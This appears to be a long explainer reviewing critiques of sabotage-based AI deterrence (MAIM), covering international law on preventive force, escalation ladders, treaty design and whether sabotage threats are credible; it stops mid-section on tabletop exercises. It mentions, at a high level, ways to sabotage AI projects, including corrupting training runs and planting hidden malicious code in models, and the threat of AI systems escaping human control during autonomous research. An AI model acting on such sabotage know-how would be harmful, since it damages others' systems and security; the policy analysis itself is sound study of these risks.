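# Critiques of Sabotage-Based AI Deterrence as a Foundation for AI Treaties

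## What is sabotage-based AI deterrence, and how is it supposed to lead to treaties?

Sabotage-based AI deterrence is a proposal for stopping any one country from using artificial intelligence to dominate the others. The great powers would warn one another that they will disable a rival's AI project if it looks likely to produce superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is weaker, and only matches human ability. Sabotage covers any deliberate disabling of a project, from quiet tampering with a training run to missile strikes on a data center. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build ASI. Supporters also expect that governments able to monitor and disable one another's projects will eventually agree on limits and let inspectors check that they are followed.

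On March 5, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. MAIM is one part of a broader strategy, which also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

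### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

The argument starts from two possible outcomes, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone, including itself, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere whichever outcome they expect.

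If the builder keeps control of its AI, the worry is that it will use the AI to develop weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes how a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new military technology faster than anyone else could counter it. In the worst case, that technology would nullify nuclear deterrence. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, or that designs a missile defense good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. An American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia.

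On this account, the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks asked listeners to imagine a company with about 200 researchers suddenly having 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become one that nobody can close. Humans would also supervise very little of the work, so a recursion could plausibly cause a loss of control. Even the builder's allies would have reason for alarm, because a promise of good intentions would not reduce that danger.

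A rival fears the size of the gap between its AI systems and the leader's. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, points out that there is no threshold that gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power. This complicates writing a treaty, because a treaty limits what each party does, while the rival fears the difference between them.

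### Why AI projects look easy to disrupt

This kind of deterrence requires a vulnerable target, and Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI development is one. It takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs to stay competitive.

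Hendrycks said in the interview that China could use one undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging program, to see nearly everything that goes on inside the leading American companies. He also said an attacker could disable the power plant next to a data center instead of attacking the data center itself. These descriptions date from 2025, and critics dispute how much lasting damage such attacks would do.

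If a government expects its rivals to notice a bid for superintelligence and wreck the project before completion, spending an enormous sum on it looks like a bad investment. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would have some effect even on a government determined to press on. Such a government would have to divert money from research into protection, and it would have a reason to prefer methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused every request for openness, its rivals would have a fairly clear idea of its intentions.

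### The escalation ladder

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, ordered from mild and covert to severe and open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously and doubts that MAIM would contain it, describes the steps in *Refining MAIM* (2025). They start with covert sabotage, followed by overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

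Delaney's version, drawn partly from the original paper, is more graphic. It begins with cyberattacks on training runs, then moves to unclaimed sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. It escalates to assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear detonations whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks China becomes much less likely to use these methods as they get more extreme.

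One reason to use an escalation ladder instead of one large threat is that it gives the target several chances to back down. Another is that the attacker can find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a small act of sabotage will make clear what a state will not tolerate if talks have failed to do so.

### The measures meant to keep it stable

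An escalation ladder by itself is only a list of ways to harm a rival, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want to add arrangements that make sabotage rarer and less likely to end in war.

The first is a set of red lines, which are stated or implied thresholds that trigger a response when crossed. The main one proposed is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vacuous as "AGI" would not shape anyone's behavior, and they expect governments to make their initial red lines more precise through continuing talks.

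Another measure is to build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks borrows the idea from nuclear planning, where "city avoidance" meant aiming missiles at military bases instead of populations. If a data center shares its power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also blacks out the city, putting the victim's government under pressure to retaliate hard. An attack on a remote site can disable the project with little other damage.

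States would also avoid making their AI projects too secure. Hendrycks argues that securing AI companies against a superpower's spies would take many years, make the companies less competitive, and make relations between states less stable. Yet the strategy also calls for developers to guard model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot get them. Companies can meet both demands only if they can keep out criminals but not Chinese or American intelligence, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable security.

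MAIM also includes transparency measures, which are the part of it that most resembles arms control. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 as a case of states giving up some secrecy for stability. Its members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. For AI, the proposals include ways to verify where advanced chips are, and data center inspections done partly by AI systems. An AI inspector might confirm that a facility follows the rules without passing on the facility's secrets.

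### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War nuclear standoff its name recalls, in what triggers a response and when it comes. Under MAD, each side keeps a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so that striking first is suicidal. The superpowers could tolerate each other's warheads as long as nobody launched them. Under MAIM, a state responds to something a rival is building on its own soil, before the rival has finished it or attacked anyone.

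Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, argues in his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his view, nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a first strike without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM institutionalizes the first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, attacks that the victim can see coming and trace to their source, and a retaliatory force that survives an attack. They find that AI offers none of the seven in the same way.

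Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference between MAIM and MAD but deny that it hurts their case. They say MAIM works by preemption, so it needs no second strike. They say it doesn't need attribution either, because a developer who fears losing a training run will be cautious whether or not anyone could prove who sabotaged it. Hendrycks had already told Frazier that the acronym was chosen largely to allude to MAD. In their view, MAIM also doesn't have to last as long as MAD. It has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

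This seems a fair answer to the complaints about retaliation, but if anything it makes the complaints about visibility worse. A state that means to act before a project is complete has to know how far along the project is, which is much harder than noticing a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a parallel with American action against Iran's nuclear program, which is a better comparison than MAD because building the weapon is already the red line for a country not officially recognized as a nuclear power. But the United States and Iran were never equals, whereas with AI each great power would be policing the other while under suspicion itself.

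Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment threatens whoever commits the act with harm elsewhere, such as economic sanctions. Most of MAIM's escalation ladder is denial, because the attacks fall on the AI project itself. MIRI notes that the top rung, which involves broader hostilities, crosses into punishment. Strategists often regard denial as more stable than punishment, provided that it works, so a regime that had to rely on its top rung would be more dangerous than MAIM as proposed.

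The other pair is preventive and pre-emptive attack. A pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent threat, while a preventive attack aims to stop one that may arise later. Writers on MAIM use the words loosely. The original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption against projects that a rival perceives as imminent threats. But Hendrycks described to Frazier a process that might yield superintelligence "say a year later". Sabotaging a project a year from completion is preventive in the usual sense, and governments find preventive attacks much harder to justify.

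### Three claims about MAIM

People who argue about MAIM are often arguing about different claims:

- MAIM describes what states will do.
- MAIM is desirable.
- MAIM can grow into treaties that limit AI.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* did not make clear whether it was predicting a deterrence regime or recommending one. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might end up, not claiming that China already thought this way. But he and Khoja later wrote that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of a rival's AIs were building the next generation with full autonomy. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends steps to keep the regime stable, which only makes sense if the regime is worth having. Delaney's later review concludes that the paper defends both the prediction and the recommendation.

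Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that the forecast is right, by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70%). China must then respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60%). These are one analyst's guesses, and commenters on the review offered both higher and lower ones. One reason Delaney gives for expecting America to back down is that China may offer to limit its own AI development in exchange, so the forecast's plausibility already depends partly on some kind of bargain.

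Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a MAIM crisis that turns into nuclear war, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Readers will accept some risk of escalation to get a long pause if they think making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without one, but not if they put more weight on nuclear winter.

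The claim about treaties matters most for AI governance, but its defenders have explained it the least. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can start from what each nation can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". Roughly, each power would begin with its spies and cyberweapons, then use the prospect of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. A rival would agree if it preferred inspections to losing its data centers. Talks would turn a vague sense of what is intolerable into stated limits, and inspections would then supplement spying as the main source of confidence. The parties to the resulting agreement could detect violations and also stop them, because they would still have the means of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt on any other terms.

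MAIM is unusual in that force comes before the agreement. MIRI recalls that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In that proposal, force upholds an agreement that already exists. Both approaches might end in much the same agreement, perhaps one like that proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to today's safe applications.

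The three claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. The forecast could be right without a treaty following. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept building, only more slowly. MAIM could also be worth having without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say its minimal forms don't require one, and they would consider it useful even if it only slowed a reckless rival. And someone could find the threats repugnant while believing that nothing else would get governments to negotiate.

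### What a treaty needs from its foundation

MIRI's essay offers a checklist for successful deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterrer must have a believable capability to respond, and a believable will. The cost it threatens must outweigh the gain, and the target must be responsive to costs and benefits in the first place. A treaty on AI would ask for some of the same things and for others besides. There are five that it could hardly do without:

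- A lawful basis. Governments that sign have to defend in public the means by which they reached the agreement and will enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that the world does not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to shift.
- Leverage. Each party needs a reason to prefer signing to carrying on as before, and the reason has to last after the signing.
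- Honest disclosure. The parties have to declare what they have: how many chips, in which data centers, doing what. An agreement that starts from false declarations limits only the projects its members chose to mention.
- An agreed limit. Deterrence may get by with some ambiguity, as Hendrycks and Khoja maintain. A treaty has to state what it forbids in terms that two hostile governments will read in the same way.
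- A way to check the limit. Delaney thinks that the survival of any MAIM regime over years or decades "depends crucially on verification", because a state that cannot confirm its rival's compliance is under pressure to cheat first.

Leverage, limits and checking have rough counterparts on MIRI's list, but lawfulness and honesty do not. An illegal threat can still frighten a government, and a threat can restrain a government that lies about everything it owns if the other side's spies are good enough. MAIM could therefore succeed as deterrence and still be a poor basis for a treaty.

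### The main contributions, March 2025 to April 2026

- March 5, 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues publish *Superintelligence Strategy*.
- March 13, 2025: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, respond for RAND.
- April 11, 2025: David Abecassis of MIRI publishes *Refining MAIM*.
- Between March and September 2025: Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, publish *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.
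- August 14, 2025: Jason Ross Arnold publishes *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety funds and Hendrycks edits.
- September 2025: Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, contribute to a joint collection from RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania.
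- September 22, 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, publish *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.
- December 9, 2025: Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, publishes *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.
- 2026: Mazarr, of RAND, publishes *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.
- April 27, 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, set out a further proposal from RAND.

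## Do sabotage threats legitimize preventive attack?

A treaty needs a lawful basis, and critics doubt that threats of sabotage can supply one. Under MAIM, governments would announce that a rival's domestic research can be grounds for attack. If the great powers keep saying this, and plan and train for such attacks, attacking a country over what it might do later starts to look like ordinary statecraft. Smaller powers could use the same argument to justify attacking a neighbor's biology labs or missile defenses. A treaty that grew out of such threats, and still relied on them for enforcement, would also legitimize preventive attack.

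Eight days after the original paper came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is "unilateral and coercive", a phrase Hendrycks and Khoja quote from the RAND commentary. Coercion alone doesn't discredit the threat, since sanctions are coercive too and governments often negotiate under pressure. The bigger problem is that the threat is unilateral, because under MAIM each state decides for itself what its rival is building, whether that is tolerable, and how hard to strike.

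### What the law on force allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against one another. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) describes two exceptions, which allow a state to use force if the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council will not authorize strikes on MAIM's main targets, the United States and China, because each would veto a strike on itself. The legal case for MAIM therefore has to rest on self-defense.

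The ban on threats matters because MAIM relies mostly on threats. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government therefore can't make such a threat lawful by saying that it hopes never to act.

Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar whose analysis Middle East Eye reported in June 2025, lists three positions on how early a state may use force in self-defense. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred. A looser one also allows it against an imminent attack. The loosest allows force against threats further in the future, especially threats to a state's existence, and Milanovic says most international lawyers consider it "legally untenable". Karl Mueller similarly writes, in a note to his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that pre-emptive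 war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not.

However, "imminent" can be read broadly. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, defends such a reading in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Lawyers used to take the word to mean that the attack was about to start. After September 11, 2001, some lawyers, including Schmitt, argued that this reading would force a state to wait too long when an attack could come without warning. Under Schmitt's alternative, the adversary must have the capability to attack and be irrevocably committed to doing so, and the defender must have reached its last window of opportunity to protect itself. Schmitt considers a strike that fails any of these conditions preventive and sees no legal basis for it without a Security Council resolution.

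### Can self-defense cover a threat that is a year away?

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has begun an intelligence recursion that might yield superintelligence in a year. China considers a missile strike on the company's data center and asks its lawyers whether the strike would meet Schmitt's test.

China would have trouble identifying the armed attack, since running a data center isn't one. It would have to point to some later event in which the United States used weapons that its AI hadn't yet designed.

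Showing commitment would be no easier. Iran's leaders had talked about destroying Israel for 25 years, and Schmitt still concluded that reasonable lawyers would disagree about whether Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran were legal. American officials have said nothing comparable about China. But Schmitt also thinks a state that makes threatening statements should bear the risk that others will believe them. On that view, a government that boasts about its coming AI dominance gives its rivals a slightly better legal argument for attacking.

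Schmitt would count a weapon that an adversary is likely to acquire soon as a capability. That makes some sense for a nuclear bomb, whose effects are well known, but it is much harder to justify for an AI system whose abilities even its developers can't predict a year ahead.

The strongest argument for MAIM's defenders is the last window of opportunity. If a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, a rival's last chance to act might come long before any attack. Schmitt describes a similar dilemma for Israel, which might have been unable to reach an Iranian weapon once it was underground. But lawyers disagree about when such a window opens. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra says the argument depends on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon at that moment. A training run with a year left is far from the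 equivalent stage.

As UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan argued that a state with good evidence for using preventive force should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refuses to act, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment (quoted in Iranians.global's *Expert Opinions*). This is less convincing when the suspected state can veto any resolution and the time to act may be short. But it exposes a problem with the escalation ladder. Sabotage is supposed to start early, while mild measures can still work, which is when the claim that nothing else will work is least believable. By the time that claim is more believable, the remaining options may be missile strikes.

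Many people would find loss of control the most sympathetic reason to stop a foreign AI project, but an accident is not an armed attack by a state, so Article 51 doesn't cover it. States can plead necessity when they break a rule of international law to avert a grave peril, but that plea cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Most lawyers consider the core of the ban on force to be such a norm.

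So self-defense doesn't justify attacking a project years from completion. It might justify attacking one months away, but only under the most permissive reading of the law and with evidence of hostile intent that no government is likely to have.

### Sabotage that falls short of an armed attack

Most of this applies to missiles. The lower rungs of the ladder are harder to classify, and governments disagree about them.

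International law has no general ban on spying, so watching a rival's training run is probably lawful. Corrupting the run without damaging equipment is less clearly lawful. Few governments would call it a use of force, but it could break the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Some governments would also say it violates sovereignty, though Britain denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations.

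Sabotage that causes physical damage may itself count as an armed attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malicious code that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Schmitt notes that the United States and Israel allegedly created it. Some of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a guide to how international law applies to cyber conflict, thought Stuxnet was serious enough to qualify as an armed attack. Burning out thousands of AI chips, or disabling the power plant that feeds them, could also qualify. The saboteur would then legally be the attacker, even if it had presented itself as the defender, and the victim would have its own right of self-defense.

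The charge of legitimizing preventive war therefore mostly doesn't apply to the bottom of the escalation ladder, but quiet sabotage may still be unlawful. A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force, only in response to a breach of international law by the target. Building superintelligence does not currently breach international law. If the great powers signed a treaty that banned it, some of the sabotage that MAIM proposes could become a lawful response to a violation. The treaty would have to come before the sabotage, whereas MAIM's defenders have the reverse order in mind.

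### How governments reacted in 1981 and 2025

The response to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor gives some idea of how the world would receive a strike on an AI project. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, Osirak, on June 7, and Israel called the attack anticipatory self-defense. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned it as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members voted for the resolution, including the United States and Britain, according to the Council's voting record.

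The resolution's preamble also mentions that Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iraq had joined and accepted inspections, but Israel still bombed one of its facilities. This is one of the more worrying features of the case for anyone trying to build a treaty, because governments have less reason to agree to inspections if complying with them offers no protection from attack.

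The reaction in June 2025 was much more divided. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and military leadership on June 13, and the United States joined in on June 21 and 22. Several Security Council members condemned Israel's attack, as Xu recounts, but the Council passed no equivalent of Resolution 487. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany report strong condemnations from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, published by Just Security. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

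The explanations Israel and the United States gave for attacking Iran suggest that preventive attack has not become acceptable. In a letter to the Security Council quoted by Just Security, Israel described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs. The United States, in a letter ten days later, claimed to be acting in collective self-defense. Both governments tried to justify their actions under existing rules rather than assert a right to destroy a program because it might become dangerous.

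Most of the lawyers weren't persuaded. Milanovic thought Israel's attack on Iran "almost certainly illegal". Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the strikes had much more in common with preventive war than with self-defense. He finds no sign that states have acquired a new right of "forcible counterproliferation". Even the United States, Israel's closest ally, considered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor unlawful. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, but both Israel and Syria were keeping quiet about the attack, and a lack of protest doesn't create a legal rule.

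Cohen and Shany come closest to a full defense of Israel, but their reasoning would do little to support MAIM. They accept that there is no right of preventive self-defense. They argue instead that Israel and Iran were already at war, through Iran's proxies and two direct exchanges of fire in 2024, so Israel was escalating an existing conflict. The United States and China are not at war, so a strike on a data center would need its own legal justification.

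Iran was also failing to meet a specific obligation. The day before Israel attacked, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found it in breach of its safeguards agreement under the NPT. No AI developer is violating a comparable obligation, because no government has promised not to build superintelligence.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, Milanovic made much the same argument in Middle East Eye, saying that no Iranian attack was imminent even on the broadest understanding of the word. Preventive force may draw less diplomatic backlash than it did in 1981, at least when powerful states and their allies use it, but most lawyers still think it is illegal.

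### The reply that dominance is the real aggression

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the RAND objection, saying it "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival threatening to stop it is trying to preserve some balance of power.

This argument has some merit. A country can gravely wrong its neighbors without attacking them, and it would be strange if they had to wait while it built the means to subjugate them. The law's focus on armed attack may be out of date for a technology like AI.

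But the argument requires states to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research, and the two can look nearly identical from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, doubts that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". A data center full of AI systems writing code might be producing a better office assistant, a weapon that cancels out nuclear deterrence, or both.

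The reply also applies to the United States at least as much as to China. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and as evidence they quote the heads of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a serious attempt at superintelligence is aggression, China may already have a claim to sabotage American laboratories. An American government that endorsed the principle would have to accept that claim or explain why its own companies are an exception.

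The claim that falling behind would be fatal is also weak. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state high confidence that it could disarm a well-organized nuclear power. Even near-perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a city or releasing an undersea drone near a port. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the race keeps its main guarantee of survival, so it is hard to argue that it must attack now. However, Fearon is writing about AGI, and his argument might not apply to superintelligence.

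Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because the norm that emerged during the Cold War was to tolerate the other side's arsenal, with no accepted right to bomb the factories that produced it. American officials did consider attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but the Johnson administration decided against it in 1964, shortly before China's first test.

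Some people in Washington seem to be growing more open to preventive strikes on AI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), from the news site Futurism, covers proposals by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項*, from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026), gives more detail. Stokes wants the government to rehearse how and when it might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI first. The options run from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on data centers, which Stokes admits could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it extremely reckless to bomb a data center over what it might be used for.

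In China, Hu Xijin, the former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, responded that the country should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland and bases in Asia. His response does not reflect a shared understanding of what is intolerable. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government. Still, if this is how norms are adapting, each side is getting used to the idea of attacking the other but is no more willing to accept an attack on itself.

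*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The strikes were wartime retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign, so they provide little evidence about whether states would accept a peacetime attack meant to stop AI research.

### Is MAIM only a description?

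The original paper also defends MAIM as a description of a situation the great powers are already in. A forecast of sabotage doesn't endorse it, and could be correct even if every act it predicts is illegal. But that defense doesn't cover the paper's advice to publish escalation ladders, clarify red lines and keep data centers exposed, which is meant to turn a dangerous tendency into an accepted practice. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that norms should become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation". They therefore agree with their critics that the regime would make some preventive attacks more legitimate, but disagree about whether that would be bad. They can reasonably answer that frightened states would attack anyway, and that an attack after several clear warnings is better than one without any. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty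 would still want to know who decides when enough warnings have been given.

### Force that a treaty authorizes

Some supporters of an AI treaty also want it backed by force, which can make their position sound the same as MAIM. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong discussion of the MAIM paper, remarks that Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *Time* resembles MAIM's escalation ladder in broad outline.

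The difference is who sets the rule and when. Yudkowsky's airstrikes would enforce an existing agreement, and a chapter on compliance in the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes the same distinction. The threats it describes come from a coalition of compliant states and respond to violations of well-defined standards, whereas the danger of a pre-emptive strike arises partly because no such standards exist. The chapter also recommends trying other penalties, such as cutting off chips and restricting trade, with clear triggers for each.

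Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to develop superintelligence. Military action would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, would have to target only the prohibited activity, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. They spelled out when force is acceptable partly to make the deterrent clearer and partly to make force harder to misuse.

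A treaty doesn't make force lawful just by authorizing it, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations override those in any other agreement. Countries that join might be able to consent in advance to intervention against themselves. The African Union's founding treaty does something like this by giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, though lawyers dispute whether it could act without the Security Council's authorization. Yudkowsky's article discusses "a country outside the agreement", which is legally the hardest case because that country has not consented to anything.

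Action against a state outside an AI treaty would be lawful if the UN Security Council authorized it. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto on the Council. If all five supported the treaty, they could ask the Council for that authorization. This wouldn't work against one of the five, which could veto the resolution, but states that threaten one another on their own authority don't have the option at all.

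A treaty negotiated under MAIM could end the permission for preventive attack only if its members gave up the right to judge violations on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the members to keep their means of sabotage. If each member also kept the right to decide when to use them, the treaty would add rules and inspections, but each member could still decide alone to attack.

### A treaty that began with a promise not to attack

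India and Pakistan instead agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. After the strike on Osirak, Pakistani officials worried that India might attack the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two governments signed the agreement on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in 1991. Each side promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear facilities, including reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants.

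Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the nuclear facilities they have promised not to attack, with their locations. The exchanges continued after the Kargil war of 1999 and during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002. Although the two countries were bitter rivals with little trust in each other, they ruled out preventive attack on the sites each had most reason to fear.

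The agreement has no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment site off its first list. It also does not limit either country's nuclear weapons. Both countries tested them in 1998 and have enlarged their arsenals since. A similar agreement for AI, or the pledge of restraint that Mazarr proposes, would protect data centers without stopping the AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja would have good reason to call that inadequate, since they want to stop the race.

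The promise not to attack gave both governments a reason to disclose some of their facilities, because it covers the facilities on the lists. Under MAIM, a government that gave its rival a list of data centers would be helping it choose targets.

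## Are the threats credible enough to bring a rival to the table?

A government might threaten sabotage even if its lawyers object. But the threat would help in negotiations only if the rival believed it and preferred making concessions to carrying on. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this kind of leverage to lead to inspections.

Four of the seven conditions on MIRI's deterrence checklist, which David Abecassis drew up in April 2025, bear on leverage, and the other three concern red lines. The state making the threat must be believably able and believably willing to carry it out, the threatened losses must exceed what the target stands to gain, and the target must respond to the prospect of such losses. Meeting all four at once is hard because the attacks a government would readily carry out do limited damage, while the ones that would do lasting damage could start a war between nuclear powers.

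### How much damage could an attacker do?

Corrupting a training run is among the mildest options. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI thinks they would plausibly notice tampering long before the run finished. They could then restart the run or go back to the last saved version that worked.

Malicious code that destroys hardware would do more harm. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, but MIRI says it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips might be harder to destroy in bulk, because they vary in design and sit in facilities run by different companies, any of which could cut the power once it noticed a problem. A single operation against a different kind of machine is weak evidence of how an attack on chips would go, but even one five times as effective as Stuxnet would leave nearly half the chips running.

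Hitting every target would be hard with missiles too. RAND's critics of MAIM count the targets in the hundreds, and Mazarr thinks hitting them all would require nuclear weapons. Delaney also mentions in a footnote that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States could recognize as non-nuclear before the missiles landed.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 show that such buildings are easy to hit from nearby, but they provide little evidence about whether China could hit enough data centers in Virginia or Texas.

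The victim of an attack might also recover quickly. Chipmakers keep producing new chips, and a government under attack could move the surviving ones from ordinary customers to its leading AI project. A strike that destroyed most of a country's AI hardware might therefore set back that project by much less than the damage suggests.

There are some good arguments that the threats are credible. Compute is still centralized and slow to harden, and Delaney suggests a subtler form of sabotage, in which China plants hidden malicious code in American training runs or merely claims to have. If American generals can't trust their own AI models, they can't use them for the military work that would make the American lead decisive. This seems like one of the better ideas in the debate, since a bluff might be enough and no physical attack is needed. At the other extreme, a few nuclear detonations high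 in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years.

But the projects that a rival would need to sabotage may get smaller. A commenter on Delaney's review estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 243-fold in five years, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million. A government could hide a project of that size far more easily than a giant data center.

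### What happens in tabletop exercises

Nobody has tried to stop a superpower's AI project by force, so role-playing exercises have to substitute for historical evidence. According to MIRI, covert sabotage only slowed both sides down in Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Abecassis had not yet come across a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he concedes that the sample is limited.

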